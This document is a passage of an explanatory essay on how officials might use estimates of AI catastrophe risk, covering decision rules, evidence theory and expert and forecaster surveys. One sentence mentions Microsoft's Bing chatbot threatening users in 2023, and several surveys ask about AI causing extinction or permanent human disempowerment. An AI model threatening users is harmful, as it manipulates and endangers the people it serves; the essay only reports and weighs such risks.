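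*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (February 2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, replied that too high a standard makes evidence harder to get. Companies decide what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. A good record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded on its tenth launch after nine successful flights. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. Casper and his co-authors note that five of the statement's 17 signatories had undisclosed ties to companies. That is a reason to read the statement carefully, but it doesn't make the statement wrong.

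The main contribution of *Pitfalls* is its distinction between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, while process rules govern how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register large models or document how they would shut one down. Ignorance about the risks can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule now, because the rule will produce the missing information. *Pitfalls* lists 15 such measures. By its count, the European Union had fully adopted nine by February 2025, and the United States one.

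The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also favored more transparency, reporting of harmful incidents and possibly a register of capable models. Casper and his co-authors mainly objected that the statement's milestones were so vague that opponents of regulation could always say nobody had reached them.

They are right that process rules usually cost less, but they may underestimate the cost of some. Registration requires a little paperwork, while an independent risk assessment could be expensive for a small company. They also dismiss the worry that mild rules lead to harsh ones, arguing that officials would go further only if the new information persuaded them to. The White House's move toward de facto licensing in 2026 gives some reason to doubt that.

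Waiting also carries a risk that more research can't remove. Scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, and the prediction gave people a reason to look. If people had treated the lack of observed damage as a reason to do nothing, the evidence would have come later, after more damage had occurred. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that proof of an existential risk might come too late to be useful.

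### Belief and plausibility

Officials could also ask experts for more than a probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses a six-sided die to explain how this might work. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three.

| Question | Reasoning | Answer |
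|---|---|---|
| How sure can you be of rolling a star? | One side definitely has a star | 1/6 |
| How likely is a star? | One of the three sides you have seen has a star | 1/3 |
| How plausible is a star? | Four sides have a star or might have one | 4/6 |

Lohn draws on evidence theory, a branch of mathematics in which belief is the strength of the evidence for something, here 1/6. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it, here 1 − 2/6 = 4/6. The difference between them, 3/6, is ignorance. If you saw every side of the die, belief and plausibility would both equal the probability.

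An expert on AI could likewise divide her confidence into three parts that add up to 1: C for catastrophe, N for no catastrophe, and I for ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N), which leaves ignorance out. Two experts can then both say 25% and mean very different things:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in catastrophe (C), or belief | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Confidence in no catastrophe (N) | 0.75 | 0.003 |
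| Ignorance (I) | 0 | 0.996 |
| Plausibility (1 − N) | 0.25 | 0.997 |
| Probability, C/(C + N) | 25% | 25% |

Suppose two experts each put the probability of catastrophe at 25%. Expert A claims to understand the situation fully and thinks a catastrophe happens in one case out of four. Expert B has almost no evidence, and the little she has points three to one against catastrophe. More research would probably change B's estimate a great deal and A's hardly at all, so a government that heard only "25%" couldn't tell whether the research was worth funding.

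People can also disagree about the probability of catastrophe while agreeing about the evidence for it. Lohn takes two groups from an earlier study whose estimates were 0.1% and 25%. Both groups could have a belief in catastrophe of 0.0005 if the skeptics put N at 0.4995 and the worried group put it at 0.0015. They would then disagree only about how strong the case against catastrophe is. Nobody asked the groups for these values, so this is only a possibility.

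Combining experts' beliefs is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% sure of a catastrophe, another is 20% sure, and their evidence is independent. If both are ignorant about the rest, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If both are instead sure that the remaining cases are safe, two standard rules give different results. Dempster's rule discards contradictions between the experts and rescales what is left, which puts both belief and plausibility at about 4%. Yager's rule counts contradictions as ignorance, which puts belief at 3% and plausibility at 32%. AI experts mostly read the same papers, so their evidence is rarely independent. Lohn recommends a form of averaging for such cases.

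Lohn concedes that these methods can give strange and varied results, and that belief and plausibility are attempts to quantify the unknowable, just as probability is. Alexander would say that a probability doesn't have to show how much someone knows, because you can ask them. Lohn likewise advises asking experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

A government still can't tell from these answers what to do. The $3 trillion rule's break-even probability of 0.9% is below both of A's figures, so the rule is worth its cost on A's answers. For B, 0.9% lies between a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%, so the result depends on how officials treat ignorance. If they split it evenly between catastrophe and safety, B's 25% becomes about 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor see deep ignorance as a reason not to restrict AI, while Lohn expects that high plausibility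 might lead governments to act more aggressively.

### Choosing without a probability

Some decision rules, such as maximin and minimax regret, need no probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. Regret is the difference between the result you got and the best result you could have had, given how the world turned out. Under this rule, you choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

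Suppose a government has three options, with these invented losses in trillions of dollars. The losses include the cost of the rules. Even strict rules leave much of the danger in place.

| | Loss if AI is dangerous | Loss if AI is safe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Testing and reporting | 80 | 2 | 10 |
| Strict rules | 70 | 40 | 40 |

If AI is dangerous, strict rules are best, with a loss of 70. The regret is then 100 − 70 = 30 for light rules and 10 for testing and reporting. If AI is safe, light rules are best, and the regret is 2 for testing and 40 for strict rules. Testing and reporting is therefore the best choice under minimax regret, because its largest regret is 10. Under maximin, the best choice would be strict rules, because their worst loss is 70, compared with 80 for testing and 100 for light rules. Minimax regret is less cautious here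 because it counts only the part of the loss that a different choice would have avoided.

With these numbers, someone who minimized expected loss would also choose testing at any probability of danger between about 9% and 79%, so people could disagree widely about the danger and still agree on the policy. The table also shows a limit of "no regret" policies. Testing does some good if AI is dangerous and costs little if it's safe, but strict rules would still have saved another $10 trillion in the dangerous case.

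Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody would choose can change the decision. A total ban, for example, might have a loss of 30 if AI is dangerous and 90 if it's safe. Its largest regret would be 90, the highest of any option. But the ban lowers the best possible loss in the dangerous case from 70 to 30, so the largest regret rises to 70 for light rules and 50 for testing, while for strict rules it stays at 40. The government should now choose strict rules, even though their losses haven't changed.

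Minimax regret doesn't really avoid probabilities either. With two options and two possible states of the world, it gives the same answer as assigning each state a 50% chance. If the $3 trillion regulation in the earlier example removed just one five-hundredth of the danger of a $3,400 trillion catastrophe, rejecting it would bring a regret of $3.8 trillion if AI is dangerous. Adopting it would bring a regret of $3 trillion if AI is safe, so minimax regret favors adoption. Anyone who considers a 5% estimate too poorly founded to justify restrictions has even less reason to accept a method that in effect assumes a 50% chance.

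## What expert surveys and forecasting panels report

An official who uses the break-even test needs at least a rough probability of catastrophe, and most published estimates come from asking people. Individual answers range from 0% to 100%, partly because people disagree about AI and partly because surveys ask about different outcomes and time periods. For example, the same person should give one probability that AI causes human extinction at any time in the future and another that it kills a tenth of humanity by 2050.

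### The LEAP panel

The most detailed recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute. LEAP repeatedly surveys experts from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy research. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about geopolitics.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of its panel's ninth round, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Panelists estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, with separate estimates for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive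 and physical tasks by then.

| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress makes the risk five times as high by 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high by 2030. Each of these figures assumes one of the scenarios, so none is an overall forecast. An official who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would estimate the risk at 3% by 2050.

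Even at the higher figures, the $3 trillion rule from the worked example may not be worth its cost. A 5% risk by 2050 is about 2% per decade if it is spread evenly. The rule, which removes a tenth of the risk, has a break-even probability of 0.9% if the catastrophe kills every American and 9% if it kills one in ten. At 2%, the rule is worth its cost only if the catastrophe would kill at least 44% of Americans on average. LEAP's question covers catastrophes that kill anywhere from just over 10% of humanity to all of it, so whether the rule is worth its cost depends on how deadly the panel expected such a catastrophe to be.

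Optimists and pessimists on the LEAP panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and the public less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as much as 10% of humanity. Some expected warning events to prompt protective rules first, so their forecasts already account for some regulation. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. (The US export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 did not count, because Anthropic had already released them.) LEAP's risk estimates may therefore be too low for a government deciding whether to adopt its first strict rules.

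The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15%, compared with 10% for a catastrophe caused by AI. When the institute calculated AI's share of the total for each person, the median was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Panelists who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others considered the main dangers that don't involve AI to be substantial risks. Part of this disagreement may be about how to classify catastrophes. If terrorists used AI to help design a pathogen, one forecaster might count the deaths as an AI catastrophe and another as a pandemic.

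The median expert gave a 62% chance that a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, would happen before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public said 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened, there was a 50% chance it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. For the experts, this implies overall chances of roughly 31% by 2035 and 15% by 2031. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

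An event that killed 50 people would be a warning and might change what voters want from regulation, but it would add almost nothing to L, the loss in the break-even formula. At $10 million a life, the loss would be $500 million.

Cybercrime is a larger ordinary cost. The median expert expects victims to report losses of $46 billion to the FBI in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The $3 trillion rule costs $300 billion a year, so preventing all of the extra $24 billion would not cover its cost. If progress is rapid, the median expert also gives roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

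### Risk specialists and safety leaders

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts from several countries were more worried about disasters of intermediate size. They took part in a three-round Delphi study in late 2025, in which participants give ratings, see how the group answered, and can then revise their ratings.

In that 2026 paper, the experts judged that under business as usual, 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If governments and companies took pragmatic safety measures, the number fell to five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power.

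If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. LEAP's experts gave about a 15% chance to an event by 2031 that would need to kill only 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the 24 risks overlap and some, such as unemployment, could cost $100 billion without a single event that LEAP would count. The Delphi study's two examples also differ greatly in size, since at $10 million a life, a million deaths are a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the $100 billion threshold.

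People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates than LEAP's experts. In February 2026, before a small meeting called the Summit on Existential Security, the organizers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people said 70% or more.

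The question didn't mention AI, although most attendees worked on it. One respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about and mainly worried about indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapsed. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. The 25% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone. The organizers also chose attendees for being leaders in this field, and few people would choose to work on existential risk if they thought it negligible.

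An audience at Harvard University gave higher figures still. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before the event, the median answer to a question about extinction or severe disempowerment from AI was in the 40% to 60% range. The organizers adapted the question from a survey of AI researchers, whose median answer was 5%, but added a parenthetical about "unimpeded" development. The audience was also self-selected.

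### What researchers worry about most

Surveys of AI researchers as a whole give a calmer picture. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking for probabilities. They invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who had posted AI papers on a preprint site between January 2020 and February 2024, and analyzed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024.

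Of the 3,718 people who answered the question, only 3% named existential risk as a worry. Another 4% named alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will follow human values and stay under human control, which the team counted separately. The most common worries were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). Overall, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

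O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a "normal" technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The answers suggest that extinction is the main concern of few researchers. But a researcher who thought AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 90% chance of spreading harmful misinformation could reasonably name misinformation as the bigger worry. The 3% is a share of researchers, not a probability of extinction, so it is compatible with a median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction.

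### AI Impacts' surveys since 2016

The 5% comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites people who have published at leading AI conferences and, since 2023, people who have published in a leading journal. Most questions stay the same from one survey to the next.

In 2016, 352 researchers answered. One question asked them to imagine machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives these medians:

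| Long-run effect | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% |

The figures add up to only 80% because each is the median for a separate outcome. "Extremely bad" could also include disasters that leave most people alive, so the 5% is not an estimate of extinction alone.

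The 2022 survey ran from June 12 to August 3 and had 738 respondents. For the next survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part between October 5 and 24, 2023. In the most widely quoted question, respondents estimated how likely future advances in AI were to lead to human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, which was so much higher because some people gave very high answers.

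Other respondents were randomly assigned one of two variants of the question. The median was also 5% for the same outcome within 100 years, but 10% for extinction or disempowerment that results from people being unable to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so its probability should have been lower. The difference suggests that wording strongly affects the answers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median for something like extinction was at least 5% on every version of the question, in every survey up to 2023.

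The 100-year version is useful for the break-even test because it has a time limit. Its median answer of 5% is about 0.5% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. That is below the 0.9% needed to justify the $3 trillion rule if the rule removes a tenth of the risk. Someone who accepted the median and the even spread should reject the rule unless it removed at least 17% of the risk. The same 5% could justify the rule if most of the risk fell in the next decade or two.

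*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a 2023 survey in which 68% of AI researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so about a third of all respondents were optimistic but saw a real danger of disaster. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

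The researchers' forecasts of timing changed more than their estimates of danger. In 2022, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and a year later that date had moved up to 2047. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2023 as in 2016.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 survey, which again went to people who had published at top venues. The paper's title sums up their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought."

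Another team asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 extinction question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates but widened the range of uncertainty, mostly toward higher risk. These answers add little to the human ones, since language models learn from what people have written, probably including articles about these surveys.

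### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams and could revise them. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining, and catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

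| Median forecast by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The expert figures for AI come from the AI specialists. Their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is 3%, so quoting the experts' 6% as that risk would double it. Unlike AI Impacts' question, the extinction question does not cover a future in which AI systems hold power permanently and millions of people survive.

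Opinions varied widely within the groups as well as between them. Even without the seven people who answered exactly zero, estimates of the probability of extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

If the $3 trillion rule reduced only the risk of extinction, this disagreement would change the decision about it. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.05% per decade if spread evenly, so the rule would not be worth its cost even if it removed the whole risk. The AI experts' 3% is about 0.4% per decade, so the rule would have to remove more than a fifth of that risk to be worth its cost. Both groups thought a catastrophe that fell short of extinction was several times as likely, and including those deaths would strengthen the case for the rule.

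The tournament's AI experts put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. Four years later, LEAP's experts put it at 10%, even assuming rapid progress. The two panels had different members, and LEAP's includes many economists and policy specialists, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

### Warnings from inside the companies

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes how his posts led others at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to speak out.

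*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates from several AI researchers. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, without a time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, later said the chance that AI could lead to human extinction was at least 10%. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* describes a video in which he called that "ridiculously high".

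Hubinger's estimate fits the worked example because it is the probability that everyone dies within ten years. At 10%, the $3 trillion rule is worth its cost if it removes just 1% of the risk. Williams's figure is the only one of the four with an explicit condition about regulation, so it is the closest match for p, the probability of catastrophe without the rule.

These four people know the technology well, and some have seen systems that the public has not. But they chose to share their estimates, and a colleague who thought the risk was one in a thousand would have had much less reason to post about it. The estimates show that some senior researchers believe the danger is high and near, but we can't infer from them what the typical employee thinks.

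More employees of AI companies have signed warnings that give no probabilities. In July 2026, 1,171 people at the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

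In autumn 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This suggests that unease extends beyond safety campaigners. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, by contrast, researchers were divided over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Opinion may have shifted, but the two surveys asked different questions. A preference for slowing down also doesn't show how likely a researcher thinks catastrophe is. Someone who puts the risk at 2% might want a slowdown because she thinks little would be lost, while someone who puts it at 20% might oppose one because he expects other countries to continue.

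### The estimates side by side

The table groups the survey medians by outcome. It leaves out the University College London survey and the autumn 2026 survey, whose published results are shares of respondents rather than medians. It also leaves out estimates by individual employees.

| Outcome | Period | Who answered | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.38% |
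| Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | AI experts, 2022 tournament | 3% |
| Extinction from any cause | By 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 1% |
| Extinction from any cause | By 2100 | Experts, 2022 tournament | 6% |
| Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment caused by AI | No limit | AI researchers, 2023 | 5% |
| Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment caused by AI | Within 100 years | AI researchers, 2023 | 5% |
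| The same, through inability to control AI | No limit | AI researchers, 2023 | 10% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | Existential risk specialists, February 2026 | 25% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect of AI that outperforms people at every task | No limit | AI researchers, 2016 and 2023 | 5% |
| Death of over 10% of humanity within five years, caused by AI | By 2030 | LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.08% (slow progress), 1% (rapid) |
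| Death of over 10% of humanity within five years, caused by AI | By 2050 | LEAP experts, 2026 | 1% (slow), 5% (rapid) |
| Death of over 10% of humanity within five years, caused by AI | By 2100 | LEAP experts, 2026 | 2% (slow), 10% (rapid) |
| Death of over 10% of humanity within five years, caused by AI | By 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 2.1% |
| Death of over 10% of humanity within five years, caused by AI | By 2100 | AI experts, 2022 tournament | 12% |
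| Death of over 10% of humanity within five years, from any cause | By 2100 | LEAP experts, 2026 | 15% (rapid) |
| Death of over 10% of humanity within five years, from any cause | By 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 9% |
| Death of over 10% of humanity within five years, from any cause | By 2100 | Experts, 2022 tournament | 20% |
| AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By the end of 2050 | LEAP experts, 2026 | 62% |
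| Catastrophic outcome from a single type of AI risk, such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2025–2030 | Delphi study experts, late 2025 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

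## How far the estimates can be trusted

Officials can use a survey median only if different wording or different respondents would give roughly the same result. For extinction risk, changing the wording can change the median enormously.

### Percentages and odds

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100. Their median answer was 5%, close to the experts' 6%. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of events with known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then gave their odds of human extinction in the form "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller than 5%. For extinction caused by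 AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

In the worked example, a 2% chance that every American dies gives an expected loss of $68 trillion, while a 1 in 30 million chance gives about $113 million, which is small by the standards of government spending.

Either version could mislead. A request for a percentage may make people think of whole numbers between 1 and 99, while a list that includes lightning deaths and future presidents may push them toward tiny numbers. The institute also changed the format and the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which caused the drop.

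AI Impacts doubts that its respondents say 5% when they mean something far smaller. A researcher who believed the risk was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would presumably enter 0 or 1. Researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also give figures similar to, or slightly higher than, those of researchers who haven't. These are good reasons to expect a weaker effect among researchers, but the institute tried the odds version of the question only on the public. Even a much weaker effect would matter, since a hundredfold reduction would lower the researchers' median from 5% to 0.05%.

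The wording of other questions certainly affects AI researchers' answers. The 2023 survey's date of 2047 was for machines outperforming people at every task. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates should have been much closer.

Survey results are sometimes reported as probabilities when the question asked for something else. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panelists what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that the rapid-progress scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert answered 23%, and the institute at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panelist who saw a 51% chance that everyone would choose that scenario, and a 49% chance that nobody would, had no obvious way to answer. After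 critics pointed this out, the institute corrected the description in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

### Who answers

AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take its 2023 survey of researchers, but he declined after reading the questions. He explains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". To answer some of them, respondents had to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will eventually exist, which not every researcher believes. Dietterich thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

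Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. She noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and she suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply because they get less email.

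If skeptics like Dietterich leave and worried researchers stay, the median will be too high. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents $50 and sending a vague invitation that described the topic as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see only the first three pages, and extinction first came up on the third.

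Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end of the survey. The median would still be 5% even if the 5% who dropped out were the least worried of all and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the second question on extinction.

The most convincing check is that respondents who had discussed the social effects of smarter-than-human machines at most a few times also gave a median of 5%. Only 10.3% of all respondents called the topic a particular interest, so AI safety specialists cannot have made up much of the sample.

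Some groups were less likely to take part. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had been undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate and gave higher estimates of the risk, so a more balanced sample might have produced slightly higher estimates.

These checks make it unlikely that a committed minority produced the 5%. They provide much less information about the 85% of invited researchers who never answered. In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts gave people who declined a quick way to explain why. Only 12 explained, and two of them wanted to avoid consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as support for slowing AI down.

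Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had carefully analyzed the risk, and a higher response rate wouldn't fix that. AI Impacts largely agrees and recommends treating the answers as rough estimates. It adds that respondents may often have had something other than literal extinction in mind. If so, the 5% could refer to a loss much smaller than the death of everyone.

### Forecasts that have come due

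Some of the short-range questions in the 2022 tournament now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results for 38 of the 172 questions. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

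| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, multiplying each column would make the whole set about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the results are closely related, because faster progress in language models raises all four, so the experts' advantage is closer to one good forecast than to four.

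Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy, nuclear weapons and bioweapons, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about some climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 and the experts' was 600,000. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue.

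Mathematics has produced more surprises since then. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts and 58 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven famous problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance of this happening by 2040.

It took about a year. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes how in November Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

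Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that a week before the proof, the Metaculus forecast was still for one around 2035, though many users there had probably not updated their forecasts. After the proof, the odds on a betting market that someone would settle P versus NP, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week. Mowshowitz thinks this was an overreaction.

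Forecasters who expect rapid progress have done better on some questions. The research group Epoch AI examined predictions that 421 people made about AI in 2025. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
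|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from medium to high for the danger that its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise it. On the whole, they predicted test scores better than effects on the world, and estimating the risk of catastrophe requires predicting such effects.

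In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. The superforecasters' record is therefore no reason to prefer their estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 to the AI experts' estimate of 3%.

Waiting a few years won't settle whether the superforecasters or the AI experts are closer to the truth. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, and the AI experts' was 0.02%. If humanity survives until 2030, someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right would, by Bayes' rule, lower their confidence in the experts only from 50% to 49.995%.

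The lack of feedback may also affect the forecasts. The tournament participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They also overestimated how worried other people were. One possible explanation is that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when no result could soon prove them wrong.

Forecasters who underestimated AI progress might still have reason to raise a low estimate of risk. LEAP's experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely if progress was rapid, so a forecaster who agreed with them and had expected slow progress should now be more worried. But some skeptics already expect very capable AI and still consider extinction this century very unlikely.

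### What eight weeks of debate changed

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute studied why people disagree so much about the danger from AI. It brought together 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. For eight weeks, both groups read, discussed the risk and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The institute published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

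The participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined such a catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion a year for a million years.

| Median estimate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |

Spread evenly over the rest of the century, the skeptics' final estimate is about 0.016% per decade and the worried experts' is about 2.6%. The $3 trillion rule's break-even probability is 0.9%, so the worried experts should support the rule and the skeptics should reject it.

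Even the small change in the estimates had little to do with the debate. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to the risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

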